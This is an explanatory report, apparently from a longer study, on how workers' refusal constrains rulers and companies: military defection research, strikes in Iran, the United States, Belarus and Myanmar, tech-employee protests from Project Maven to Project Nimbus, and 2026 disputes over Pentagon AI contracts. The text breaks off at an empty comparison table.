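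They also caution that their data cannot establish cause. They recorded whether defections happened at any point up to the end of a campaign, so a general who changed sides the day before the ruler fled counts the same as one whose defection made him flee. This matters because soldiers prefer not to fight on the losing side and become more likely to defect once they expect the government to fall (Dworschak 2020, *Jumping on the Bandwagon*). In East Germany in 1989, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's decision to stay out of the uprising encouraged large-scale defections.

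Defection can also be both a symptom and a cause of a government's weakness. *The Pillars of Protest* (Dahl, Gjerløw and Rudolfsen) describes how a small sign of weakness can grow, because officials who fear a collapse leave and so bring it closer. Romania's government fell in 1989 after a week of protests, when the defence minister ordered the troops to withdraw. Neu (2018) notes that larger campaigns make military defection more likely, and a large campaign may have won without it. The real effect of refusal is therefore probably well below a factor of 46, but it is hard to say how far below.

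The wider claim that nonviolence works better than violence is now in dispute. *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026) concluded that Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, misreported some results, and that the strong advantage it reported for nonviolence disappeared under modest changes to the statistical model. Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026. Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page lists an August paper by the pair, "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong". The dispute is mainly about whether nonviolent methods work better than violent ones, so it doesn't settle how much defection matters.

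Refusal also takes different forms. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) found that nonviolent campaigns made shirking, open criticism and withdrawal of support for the government more likely, while desertion and switching sides were more likely in violent campaigns. An engineer's refusal would look more like shirking than desertion, but it can still matter. *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (Gates, Dahl and Nygård, 2016) counts soldiers who stand by as defectors and reports that defection substantially improves a nonviolent campaign's chances of success.

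In *Only a Moment in Time?*, Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026) found that between 1900 and 2019, mass protest made a transition to democracy more likely only from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s. They cite Chenoweth's finding that nonviolent campaigns succeeded 34% of the time after 2010, compared with more than 65% in the 1990s. They also suggest that since the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011, rulers seem less sensitive to the danger that their own elites will desert them.

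### Organised labour

The statistical record on workers' part in uprisings is shorter, but it supports the same conclusion. In *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019), Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig sorted mass movements from 1900 to 2006 by the social group that dominated them. Movements led by industrial workers did better at bringing democracy than all others. The abstract of their academic article, *Who Revolts?* (2019), describes this result as very robust and the evidence for middle-class movements as mixed. AI researchers are salaried urban professionals, so they are closer to the middle-class group.

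Unions seem to be part of the explanation. *Striking it Free?* (2017) reports that campaigns joined by national trade unions were more likely to win major concessions and less likely to fail in the short term. Larger campaigns also won more often, but size did not reliably protect them from failure. Dahl and colleagues contrast Tunisia with Egypt. In Tunisia, unions coordinated protests on successive days in many places and industries. Egyptian activists relied more on the crowds at Friday prayers, and their protests were less likely to last or spread.

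These studies measure whole movements, in which skilled workers are usually a small part. Individual strikes are better evidence of what a few tens of thousands of people can do when others depend on their work.

### Iran's oil workers, 1978–79

In 1978 Iran produced nearly 6 million barrels of oil a day, about a tenth of the world's supply, and oil paid for most of the government's budget. Workers at the Tehran refinery struck on 9 September, the day after troops shot demonstrators there. By late October the strike had reached the southern oil fields. About 37,000 workers took part, roughly one Iranian in a thousand. They wanted better pay, an end to martial law and the release of political prisoners. By early November they had cut production to about 1.5 million barrels a day.

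The shah then appointed a military government. It sent troops into the installations, arrested strike leaders, and threatened to dismiss the strikers and evict them from company housing. Most of them went back in mid-November, and much of the output returned. But the army didn't have enough technicians to run the fields itself, so it could not make up the loss when the workers stopped again in early December. Foreign staff began to leave in large numbers after gunmen killed Paul Grimm, an American oil executive, in Ahvaz on 23 December. Within days exports had stopped and the country was producing less oil than it used at home. The shah left Iran on 16 January 1979, about six weeks after the second stoppage began and four months after the first refinery strike.

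The strikers were careful about whom they hurt. They agreed with an envoy of the exiled opposition leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, to pump enough oil for domestic use, which helped them keep the support of people queuing for heating fuel. Electricity workers cut the power during the evening news on state television.

The oil workers had help in bringing down the shah. Millions of people marched in December, banks and government offices were also on strike, and soldiers were deserting. The last government the shah had appointed fell on 11 February, when the armed forces declared themselves neutral. But the oil workers twice cut off the state's main income, which demonstrators could not have done.

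### The American air traffic controllers, 1981

Air traffic controllers seemed to have a stronger position than oil workers. A government can run on oil reserves for weeks, but planes need controllers every minute, so the running time without them was close to zero. On 3 August 1981, about 13,000 of the roughly 17,000 federal controllers walked out. Their union, the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO), wanted higher pay and a shorter working week. Federal law forbade them to strike, and President Reagan gave them 48 hours to come back. About 1,300 did, and he dismissed 11,345 of the others.

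The Federal Aviation Administration, which runs the control system, had prepared for the strike. It used about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not struck and 900 military controllers, and cut flights to a number they could handle. Around half of the usual flights ran at first, and about three-quarters within weeks. So roughly 5,900 people, about a third of the normal workforce, kept most of the service going.

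The agency took most of a decade to rebuild its full staff, but within days it was running a service the country could put up with, and only that decided the strike. The same could be true of an AI company that lost its best engineers, since its owners might accept a slower or less reliable system for a long time rather than give in.

The controllers had little outside help. American pilots kept flying, and polls showed more support for Reagan than for the strikers, who were well paid by most people's standards. In October the government stripped PATCO of its right to represent controllers. The ban on rehiring the dismissed strikers lasted until 1993.

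### Belarus, 2020

Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, claimed 80% of the vote in the election of 9 August 2020, and police beat and detained thousands of people who protested. Within days, workers at several large state factories stopped work or held protest meetings. On 17 August, workers at a Minsk vehicle plant shouted at Lukashenko to leave when he came to speak to them. Workers also went on strike at Belaruskali, a potash company with about 16,000 employees that earned much of the country's foreign currency, though managers and strikers disagreed about how much production the strike had stopped. There is no reliable national count of the strikers.

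On the same day, presenters and technicians walked out of state television, and for a time the main channel showed an empty studio. Lukashenko soon said he had asked Russia for two or three crews of journalists, six to nine people in all, and he later thanked the Russian broadcaster RT for its help. A few visiting crews could not replace the whole staff, but enough Belarusians kept working for the broadcasts to continue. The coverage now had a more Russian slant, and viewers who disliked this could not stop it.

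Potash miners would have been much harder to replace, although Lukashenko talked of bringing in miners from Ukraine. He never had to, because the factory strikes did not last. The authorities detained strike leaders and threatened to lock factories, and managers dismissed activists. Most Belarusian employees were on fixed-term contracts, which made them easy to get rid of. When the opposition called a general strike for 26 October, most large plants kept working.

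Lukashenko also kept foreign backing and the loyalty of his security forces, both of which the shah lost. Moscow promised loans and said it had a police reserve ready to send. Belarus has riot police trained for crowds, separate from its army. Dworschak finds that governments which specialise their forces in this way have a lower risk of defection. Such units are better equipped to control crowds, so their members have less reason to expect defeat.

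### Myanmar, 2021

The refusal in Myanmar was much larger. The army seized power on 1 February 2021, and within two days staff at some 70 hospitals and medical departments had stopped work. Teachers, railway workers, bank clerks, tax officials and electricity staff followed them in what became known as the Civil Disobedience Movement. The opposition estimated that about 400,000 of roughly a million public employees were on strike. By May the authorities had suspended about 125,000 schoolteachers, more than a quarter of the total, according to the teachers' federation.

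Trains soon stopped, and most private bank branches closed for weeks. Many households refused to pay their electricity bills, and there were often no staff to collect them. The World Bank estimated that the economy shrank by 18% in the year to September 2021, though the pandemic also contributed. The army responded with arrests and dismissals, and in March security forces drove striking railway workers and their families out of their housing in Yangon. The army replaced some strikers with volunteers, new recruits and its own medical staff, but much of the work went undone.

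The generals survived because they could do without most of the strikers' work. The army had its own hospitals, companies and banks, as well as income from natural gas, Myanmar's largest source of foreign currency. A small offshore staff kept producing the gas. Foreign partners operated some of the fields, and when the French company TotalEnergies withdrew in 2022, its Thai partner took over and the gas kept flowing. The shah had lost his oil income, but the generals kept their gas income because the gas workers did not join the teachers and doctors on strike.

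A telecommunications company's refusal had a similar result. Telenor, a Norwegian firm with about 18 million customers in Myanmar, said the authorities were pressing it to switch on equipment for intercepting calls and messages. It did not want to, and sold the business in 2022. Telenor avoided carrying out the interception itself, but the buyers included a local company with reported ties to the military, so the customers' data passed to people less likely to object.

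Five years after the coup, the army still held the capital and the largest cities but had lost control of much of the rest of the country to armed groups. The strikes helped deny the generals a functioning state, and many former strikers joined or supported the armed resistance, but the strikes did not remove the generals from power.

### Mitchell on coal and oil

In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues that the physical form of an energy supply affects which workers can interrupt it, and therefore which workers can put pressure on governments. By the late nineteenth century, industrial countries depended on coal. Large numbers of men dug it underground, in small groups that managers could not easily supervise. Other men loaded it on trains and ships, and it travelled along a few fixed routes. A strike by miners, railwaymen or dockers could therefore shut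 down factories, power stations and transport across a country. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners struck about three times as often as the average for workers in major industries. Mitchell thinks this power helped workers win the vote, the right to organise and social insurance.

Oil gave workers less power than coal did. It rises partly under its own pressure, so it needs fewer people, and they work above ground where managers can watch them. Pumps and pipelines do much of the work that railwaymen did in moving coal. Tankers can change course in mid-ocean, so if workers stop the oil in one country, a company can often buy it in another. In Mitchell's account, American and European officials understood this after the Second World War, and the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe, paid for a shift towards oil partly to weaken the miners' unions.

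Britain had about 1.1 million miners in 1913, who produced roughly 290 million tonnes of coal. Iran's 37,000 oil workers produced about 300 million tonnes of oil a year. Oil holds about 45% more energy per tonne than coal, so each Iranian oil worker accounted for more than 40 times as much energy as a British miner had, although 65 years of better machinery explain part of the gap.

But the same figures weaken Mitchell's argument, because if a few people produce so much, fewer people have to agree to a strike. Iran's oil workers cut off a larger supply of energy than all of Britain's miners could have in 1913. Mitchell's argument is stronger for the countries that bought the oil. Saudi Arabia and other producers replaced much of the lost Iranian supply, so the strike threatened the shah far more than any government in Europe, even though the price of oil more than doubled.

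Another difficulty is that coal strikes had different results at different times. British miners struck for seven weeks in 1972, caused power cuts and won a large pay rise. In 1984 they struck for a year and lost. The government had built up stocks of coal before the strike, power stations burned more oil, and many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. Between the two strikes, the layout of mines and railways had changed less than the government's preparations and the miners' unity. Oil workers have lost in the same way. In Venezuela in the winter of 2002–03, managers and staff of the state oil company stopped most of the country's production to force out President Hugo Chávez. He dismissed about 18,000 of them, brought back retired workers to work alongside those who had stayed, and restored much of the output within months.

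Mitchell's critics can also point out that oil was often cheaper and easier to handle than coal, so companies would have had reason to switch even without labor disputes in the mines. Coal also did not reliably lead to democracy. Germany had some of Europe's largest coalfields and strongest unions, but Hitler destroyed the unions within months of taking power.

AI is even more flexible than oil as Mitchell describes it, because a company can copy a finished model to another data center much faster than a tanker can change ports. The supply of advanced chips is more like coal in his account, with fixed routes and few alternatives.

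### Which conditions made the difference

The four cases met the five conditions for a veto to different degrees.

| Case | Ruler needed the work | No substitutes in time | Knew what the work was for | Acted together | Enough people bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, oil workers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United States, controllers | Yes | No | Not at issue | Yes | Yes |
| Belarus, factories and television | Yes | Not at television, barely tested in factories | Yes | Briefly | No |
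| Myanmar, public employees | Only in part | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Among the groups that held together, success depended mostly on whether the government needed what the workers provided and could not get it from anyone else. The Iranian strikers met both conditions, because the shah could not do without their product or replace it. The Americans and Burmese were also brave and united. American controllers gave up their careers, and Burmese nurses risked prison or worse. Too few Belarusian factory workers stayed out to test whether Lukashenko could have replaced them.

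Four cases are too few to rule out other explanations, and the Iranian strikers also had far larger crowds supporting them than the controllers did. Outside help mattered too. Russia gave Lukashenko money and a few television crews and promised to send police, and a ruler with such support can hold out longer against almost any strike at home.

None of the four cases tests the condition that workers know what their work is for. The controllers were striking over pay, and in the other three countries everybody could see what the government was doing. An oil worker in Ahvaz knew that his oil was paying for the shah's army. Few engineers working on a general-purpose model could be as sure of how it would be used.

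## What did employee protests at technology companies win between 2018 and 2025?

Between 2018 and 2025, employee protests at American technology companies ended a few projects and changed some company rules, but most campaigns against government contracts failed. When employees won, the customer usually found another supplier or had never depended on their company.

### Project Maven

In April 2017 the US Department of Defense set up a team to bring machine learning into military intelligence. Its best-known programme, Project Maven, used AI to identify objects such as vehicles in drone footage. Google signed an 18-month contract to work on Maven that September. According to *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, most of Google's staff learned of the contract in March 2018 from the news site Gizmodo, after colleagues leaked the story.

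Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told a staff meeting that the Maven contract was "only" for $9 million. Internal emails obtained by The Intercept (2018) show that Google's business development team expected $15 million at first and eventually $250 million a year. Even $250 million would have been about a quarter of one per cent of the 2017 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company. But many people saw Maven as a trial run for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion.

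By April, more than 3,000 employees had signed a petition asking Google to cancel the contract and promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Signatures later passed 4,000, about one employee in twenty. In May, Fortune (2018) cited Gizmodo's report that about a dozen people were resigning.

A smaller refusal may have mattered as much. To compete for sensitive government work, Google needed an "air gap", a physical separation between machines holding government data and all others. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) describes how the engineers who were supposed to build it, whom colleagues called the Group of Nine, surprised their managers by refusing. Google didn't want to alienate them or go around them, and without the air gap it was at a serious disadvantage against Amazon and Microsoft. Unlike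 the people who signed the petition, the nine withheld work that the company needed and did not yet have.

On 1 June 2018 Greene told her staff that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", people familiar with the meeting told Fortune (2018). The Intercept (2018) reported the same day that Google would keep working on the project until the contract ran out in March 2019, and that it had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts. A week later the company published its AI principles, which ruled out weapons, and surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms", but allowed other work for governments and armed forces. In October, Google withdrew from the JEDI bidding, saying that it could not be sure the contract would fit the principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications.

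The petitioners had therefore won one of their two demands in part, since Google finished the Maven contract instead of cancelling it, and a narrower version of the other. Google also may not have ended its involvement in Maven completely. In March 2019 The Intercept (2019) published an email in which Kent Walker, a senior vice president, wrote that another company would take over and would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud computing service.

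### Who took over the work

Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military and intelligence customers, took over the Maven contract, according to AI News (2019), citing Business Insider. Amazon and Microsoft seem to have worked on the project too. Jack Poulson, a former Google scientist who now researches government contracts, found subcontracts worth $30 million to Microsoft from 2019 and $20 million to Amazon from 2020, Data Center Dynamics reported. These subcontracts do not mention Maven, but Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts* explains that they ran through ECS Federal, the reseller Google had worked with on Maven, under agreements whose other subcontracts do name the project.

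In *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, Poulson doubts the usual story that Palantir simply replaced Google on Maven, because public records do not show what Amazon and Microsoft did next. He also notes that Maven had expanded well beyond drone video to satellite images and social media. The Pentagon later certified Palantir as the only company able to supply the Maven Smart System, the program's main product.

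The protest changed Google's behaviour but had little visible effect on the US military's capabilities. Google had given the Pentagon nine months' notice, so the Pentagon had a working system and plenty of time to find new suppliers before Google left. There is no public sign that the programme ever stopped.

### The end of the weapons pledge

For some years after Maven, Google sold cloud computing and cybersecurity to the Pentagon but avoided direct work on weapons, according to Tech Inquiry, Poulson's research group. In December 2022, Google won a share of a $9 billion military cloud contract, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

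In February 2025 Google deleted the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* notes that the accompanying blog post, co-written by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, cited global competition for leadership in AI. The pledge had lasted six years and eight months. It was a company policy, so executives could withdraw it without asking anyone. In 2026 Google signed a classified Pentagon contract despite new staff protests.

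Google had also made protest harder to organise. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, says in Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) that the company shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She adds that layoffs have weakened workers' bargaining position across the industry.

### Dragonfly and the Google walkout

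In August 2018, two months after the Maven decision, The Intercept revealed that Google was building a censored search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly. About 1,400 employees signed a letter asking for more say over the ethics of their work, and Poulson resigned over the project. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) quotes two of the people circulating the letter, who called their position "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". They meant that staff could not be the only safeguard if they had to discover and fight each project separately.

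Dragonfly also had critics outside Google. Human rights groups campaigned against it, members of Congress questioned executives, and Vice President Mike Pence publicly told the company to stop. The press reported in December 2018 that Google's privacy staff, whom the project's managers had bypassed, objected when they learned where the project's search data came from. Google then cut off the data and moved engineers to other work. In July 2019 an executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated the project.

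Google has not launched a censored search engine in China since, so this result has outlasted the weapons pledge. The Chinese government lost nothing, because domestic search companies already served the public and complied with state censors.

The largest protest was about conduct inside Google. In late October 2018 the New York Times reported that Google had paid Andy Rubin, the creator of its Android software, $90 million when he left, although it had found a sexual misconduct accusation against him credible. Rubin denied the accusation. Organisers put together a worldwide walkout in seven days, according to Logic magazine, and an estimated 20,000 people took part (Fortune, 2020). That was equal to about a fifth of Alphabet's workforce, though some of the protesters were contractors.

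Google soon stopped forcing staff to take harassment claims to private arbitration instead of court, and a few months later it dropped forced arbitration for all disputes with its full-time employees. It refused the demand for an employee representative on its board. In 2019 two of the organisers said that managers had retaliated against them, which Google denied. Both left the company.

Staff also won partial victories on climate change. Amazon employees backed a shareholder resolution on the company's use of fossil fuels, which won 30% of the votes. They kept campaigning, and Amazon then promised to meet the goals of the Paris climate agreement ten years early. In April 2020 it dismissed two employees who had criticized it, and they later settled their case for an undisclosed sum. At Google, Waging Nonviolence (2022) credits employees with helping to bring about the company's 2020 promise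 to run its offices and data centers on carbon-free electricity. Google did not respond to their demand that it stop funding think tanks that deny climate change.

### Microsoft's army headsets

In November 2018 Microsoft won a $480 million contract to adapt its HoloLens headset, which overlays images on the wearer's view, for American soldiers. The following February, more than 100 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract, but it refused. Some of them had worked on HoloLens before the military contract and had thought it was for architects, surgeons and gamers, so they could object to the military use only after they had delivered the technology.

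Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied that the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. Microsoft had already said that employees who objected could ask to move to other work, which eases individual consciences without threatening a contract. In 2021 the US Army agreed to buy headsets worth up to $21.9 billion from Microsoft over ten years.

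The army bought far fewer headsets than that. Soldiers who tested them complained of headaches, nausea and eyestrain, Congress cut the budget, and in February 2025 Microsoft announced it was handing the programme to Anduril, a weapons maker. The headsets' defects did far more damage to the contract than the employees' letter.

### Amazon's face recognition

Amazon sold police forces a face-recognition service called Rekognition. In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union and 48 other groups asked Amazon to stop selling it to governments. In June about 500 employees signed a letter repeating the demand and asking Amazon to stop hosting Palantir's software on its cloud. Amazon continued to do both.

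Two years later, after police in Minneapolis killed George Floyd and millions of people marched, IBM said it would leave the face-recognition business. Two days after that, Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of Rekognition, and Microsoft made a similar promise the same week. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021. Boag and colleagues trace these decisions to academic research from 2016 onwards, including a 2018 study that found that commercial systems made more errors on women and people with darker skin. The employees were one part of a long campaign, and Amazon probably would not have paused police use in 2020 without the marches.

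Amazon's promise covered only police forces and one product, Rekognition. Palantir stayed on Amazon's cloud, and in 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI had begun a project using Rekognition to search images and video.

### Immigration enforcement

Employees lost most of their campaigns against contracts with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). In June 2018, while the government was separating migrant children from their parents, more than 100 Microsoft employees asked the company to end a $19.4 million contract with ICE. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the contract covered email, calendars and document storage, and the company kept it. Salesforce kept its CBP contract after about 650 employees objected. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, renewed an ICE contract worth about $200,000 and gave $500,000 to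 charities helping migrants.

Wayfair, an online furniture shop, is a useful comparison because little money was involved. In 2019 it took an order of about $200,000 for beds and other furniture for a detention camp. More than 500 employees signed a letter, and hundreds walked out. The company filled the order and gave $100,000 to the Red Cross. Its managers evidently did not want staff to decide who could be a customer, whatever the order was worth.

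In November 2019, Google dismissed several employees who had protested against a possible contract with the border agency. Google said they had broken its data-security rules. Nicholas Anway reports on the blog OnLabor that the acting general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, the board's chief prosecutor, later judged three of the dismissals "arguably" unlawful.

The exception was Chef, a small Seattle company whose software sets up and updates servers. In September 2019 Seth Vargo, a former employee, learned that ICE was a customer and deleted code he had written that Chef's products relied on. Some customers' systems stopped working. Chef restored the code within hours and at first defended the contract, but a few days later its chief executive announced that the company would not renew its contracts with ICE or Customs and Border Protection. Vargo's act came close to the soldier's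 refusal because its effect was immediate, but software can be replaced quickly when somebody has kept a copy. Chef's systems were already running again when publicity and objections from its own staff led it to change its position.

### Project Nimbus and the 2024 dismissals

In 2021 Google and Amazon won a joint contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its military. That October more than 90 Google and 300 Amazon employees published an anonymous letter asking both companies to withdraw. Google said the contract was not for weapons or intelligence work.

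*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure of the Nimbus protests largely to a contract term that prevents Google from ending the service. Employees had been able to press Google's executives to let the Maven contract lapse, but the executives gave up that option on Nimbus before most employees knew there was a contract.

In April 2024, during Israel's war in Gaza, protesters occupied Google offices in New York and California, including the office of Greene's successor, for most of a day. Police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 people that week. The campaign No Tech for Apartheid put the total at about 50 and said that some of them had only been standing nearby, but Google maintained that everyone it dismissed had taken part in the disruption. The contract that the protesters opposed continued.

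### Microsoft and the Israeli surveillance unit

In 2024 Microsoft employees began a similar campaign, No Azure for Apartheid, named after the company's cloud service. That October Microsoft fired Hossam Nasr, one of the campaign's founders, the day after he organised a vigil on the company's campus for Palestinians killed in Gaza, as In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* recounts. In 2025 Microsoft fired employees who interrupted Nadella's speeches. It said in May that a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its products to harm people in Gaza.

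On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with two Israeli publications, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was keeping a vast store of Palestinians' recorded phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had stopped providing some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

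The newspaper report led to such a decision in seven weeks, after more than a year of protest had not. Smith thanked the Guardian and said that its sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not see because of its promises about customers' privacy. By his account, even Microsoft's executives did not know what their customer was doing. But the Guardian had also relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on people who worked there, and employees occupied Smith's office during the investigation. The protests probably made the report harder to ignore, but the leakers probably contributed more than the protesters did, and suffered less for it if they stayed anonymous.

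Microsoft left its other contracts with the Israeli military in place. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings off Microsoft's servers within days of the first article. Its sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon.

### OpenAI, November 2023

The clearest employee victory of the period was at OpenAI and did not involve a government. On 17 November 2023 the company's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. OpenAI had about 770 employees and was unusual in being controlled by the board of a nonprofit, which could remove the company's leader without the investors' consent.

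By Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered Altman a job running a new AI laboratory. More than 700 people, most of OpenAI's staff, signed a letter saying that they might follow him unless the board reinstated him and resigned. The letter said that Microsoft had promised them all jobs. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted as a board member to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return.

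Sam Altman accepted conditions for his return to OpenAI. He and his ally Greg Brockman lost their board seats, one of the directors who had dismissed him stayed on, and he agreed to an outside investigation. In March 2024 the investigators concluded that his conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board.

Few groups of workers have met the conditions for a veto as fully as OpenAI's staff did. OpenAI could not have replaced 700 people before its customers and investors left. The staff knew exactly what they were refusing, and almost all of them acted together. They also risked little by refusing, since they had an offer from another employer. Going along with the board might have been the greater risk, because a pending sale of staff shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, depended on the company surviving.

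Some employees may also have felt pressure to sign the letter. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that staff had been told the company would collapse without Altman and that some were afraid of crossing him.

This case complicates the idea of employees as a check on power, because a workforce able to stop a leader can also protect him, as an army can. The nonprofit board existed partly so that it could dismiss the chief executive, and the one time it did, the staff used their strength to reverse the decision.

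### Counting outcomes

These campaigns are famous, so they are probably unusual. The Collective Action in Tech archive, which volunteers and researchers compiled from press reports, lists 506 actions by technology workers between 1969 and 2022, according to FASPE. Anway counts nearly 70 of them in 2021 and one in 2012. The archive records what workers did, but nobody seems to have used it to measure how often they got what they asked for.

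Boag and colleagues sorted 150 ethics-related actions by tech workers by type. Nearly half were letters or petitions, and only 11 were protest strikes. The researchers describe three campaigns at length, which they chose as examples of success.

*$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) found 153 worker actions at Google and Microsoft reported in American newspapers. Anonymous leaks and passive internal protests, such as petitions, each made up 22%, and lawsuits 16%. Actions peaked in the late 2010s. Abdalla believes that successes have since become rarer because companies retaliate more and write contracts that staff pressure cannot break, but the study does not count successes. The fall in actions might also reflect editors' choices about what to cover. Only about 40% of the actions matched those in an archive of worker actions, so each source misses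 many.

Pi and colleagues come closest to counting results. They coded the outcomes of 43 disputes over AI, most of them brought by members of the public and campaign groups. In their table, the organisation gave up the disputed system or plan in 16 cases. It did so in seven of the 14 disputes that involved unions, professional bodies or employee groups, and in nine of the other 29. These proportions are a poor guide to disputes in general, because the researchers picked well-documented cases for variety. In most of the 14, people such as doctors, teachers and actors were objecting to systems used on them. Only the disputes over Maven and Nimbus were mainly about a technology company's own staff objecting to its customers. The staff won the Maven dispute and lost the one over Nimbus.

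### What the wins had in common

| Campaign | Money at stake for the employer | Staff taking part | Result for the main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven | $9 million, with hopes of $250 million a year | about 4,000 | Mostly won, later undone |
| Google, Dragonfly | A return to search in China | about 1,400 | Won |
| Google, walkout | Little | about 20,000 | Partly won |
| Microsoft, headsets | $480 million, later up to $21.9 billion | more than 100 | Lost |
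| Amazon, face recognition | Not public | about 500 | Partly won after two years |
| Microsoft, ICE | $19.4 million | more than 100 | Lost |
| Wayfair, detention camp | $200,000 | more than 500 | Lost |
| Google and Amazon, Nimbus | $1.2 billion, shared | about 400 in 2021 | Lost |
| Microsoft, Unit 8200 | Not public | Unknown | Partly won |
| OpenAI, Altman's return | The whole company | more than 700 of 770 | Won |

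The number of people taking part explains little about which protests succeeded. At Google, 4,000 signatures were enough to win the dispute over Project Maven, but a walkout by 20,000 people did not win employees a seat on the board. The value of the contract explains somewhat more, since no campaign made an employer give up a signed contract known to be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But a small contract didn't guarantee a win, as Wayfair and GitHub refused their employees' demands even though little money was at stake.

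Most of the wins followed leaks or press reports. Gizmodo exposed Maven, The Intercept exposed Dragonfly, and the Guardian exposed Unit 8200's archive. Engineers seldom knew what their work was for until journalists reported it, and the publicity also brought in politicians and campaigners whom the company had to answer. Pi and colleagues find that disputes ended quickly when the harm was immediate, the blame was clear and the organisation had a cheap alternative. Maven fits this pattern only partly, because staff were objecting to harm they expected in the future.

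Employees had the most power when they could withhold something their employer did not yet have or could not keep without them, as the Group of Nine and the OpenAI staff could. The others mostly threatened a company's reputation, and that threat lost much of its force once executives decided that military work was respectable. Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) find in *Unlikely Organizers* that protests over social issues made labour organising more likely at the same company six months to a year later, partly because they brought staff into conflict with management. Even protests that failed may therefore have built some organisational power.

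No win clearly stopped a government from getting what it wanted, which would have required staff at every capable supplier to refuse. Technology workers came closest to such a broad refusal in December 2016, when more than 2,800 pledged not to help build a register of Muslims, which Donald Trump had said he would "certainly implement". About ten large companies made similar promises, and the government never built the register, though it may not have tried very hard. In 2020 three of the biggest suppliers of face recognition stepped back from police work within a few days of each other, but Clearview AI, a much smaller company that had collected billions of photographs from the internet, kept selling to the police.

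## What could employees change about the Pentagon's AI contracts in 2026?

Employees changed very little. By May 2026 six technology companies had agreed to let the Pentagon use their AI for any lawful purpose, and protest had led only one of them, OpenAI, to reopen its terms. Anthropic refused to allow any lawful use, and the government shut it out of military work.

### Anthropic's refusal

The US military began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and in July 2025 the company signed a $200 million Pentagon contract, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful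 use" language into its AI contracts.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, drawing on the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on the government or sabotage its systems. He also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, though he later retreated on that. He formalised the label on 3 March.

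The Pentagon could not stop using Claude immediately. It gave its offices up to 180 days to remove the models and required Anthropic to keep supplying them in the meantime. Anthropic's lawyers called this a contradiction, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They told the court that cancelled contracts could cost the company hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

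### OpenAI and Google sign

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline, and xAI signed one too. OpenAI had publicly backed Anthropic's two limits, and it said its deal protected them. Staff objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Employees and customers both helped win that concession, but the deal survived.

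On 27 April, Google signed an agreement allowing the Pentagon to use its Gemini models on classified networks. Hours earlier, more than 600 employees had published a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. A week later the letter had about 1,000 names, a Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan. That was about one in 200 Alphabet employees, compared with one in 20 for the 2018 petition against Project Maven, when the company had roughly half as many employees. Google told its staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

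### What Google's contract allows

The three companies' terms differ on the points that worried employees.

| | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Safety filters |
|---|---|---|---|
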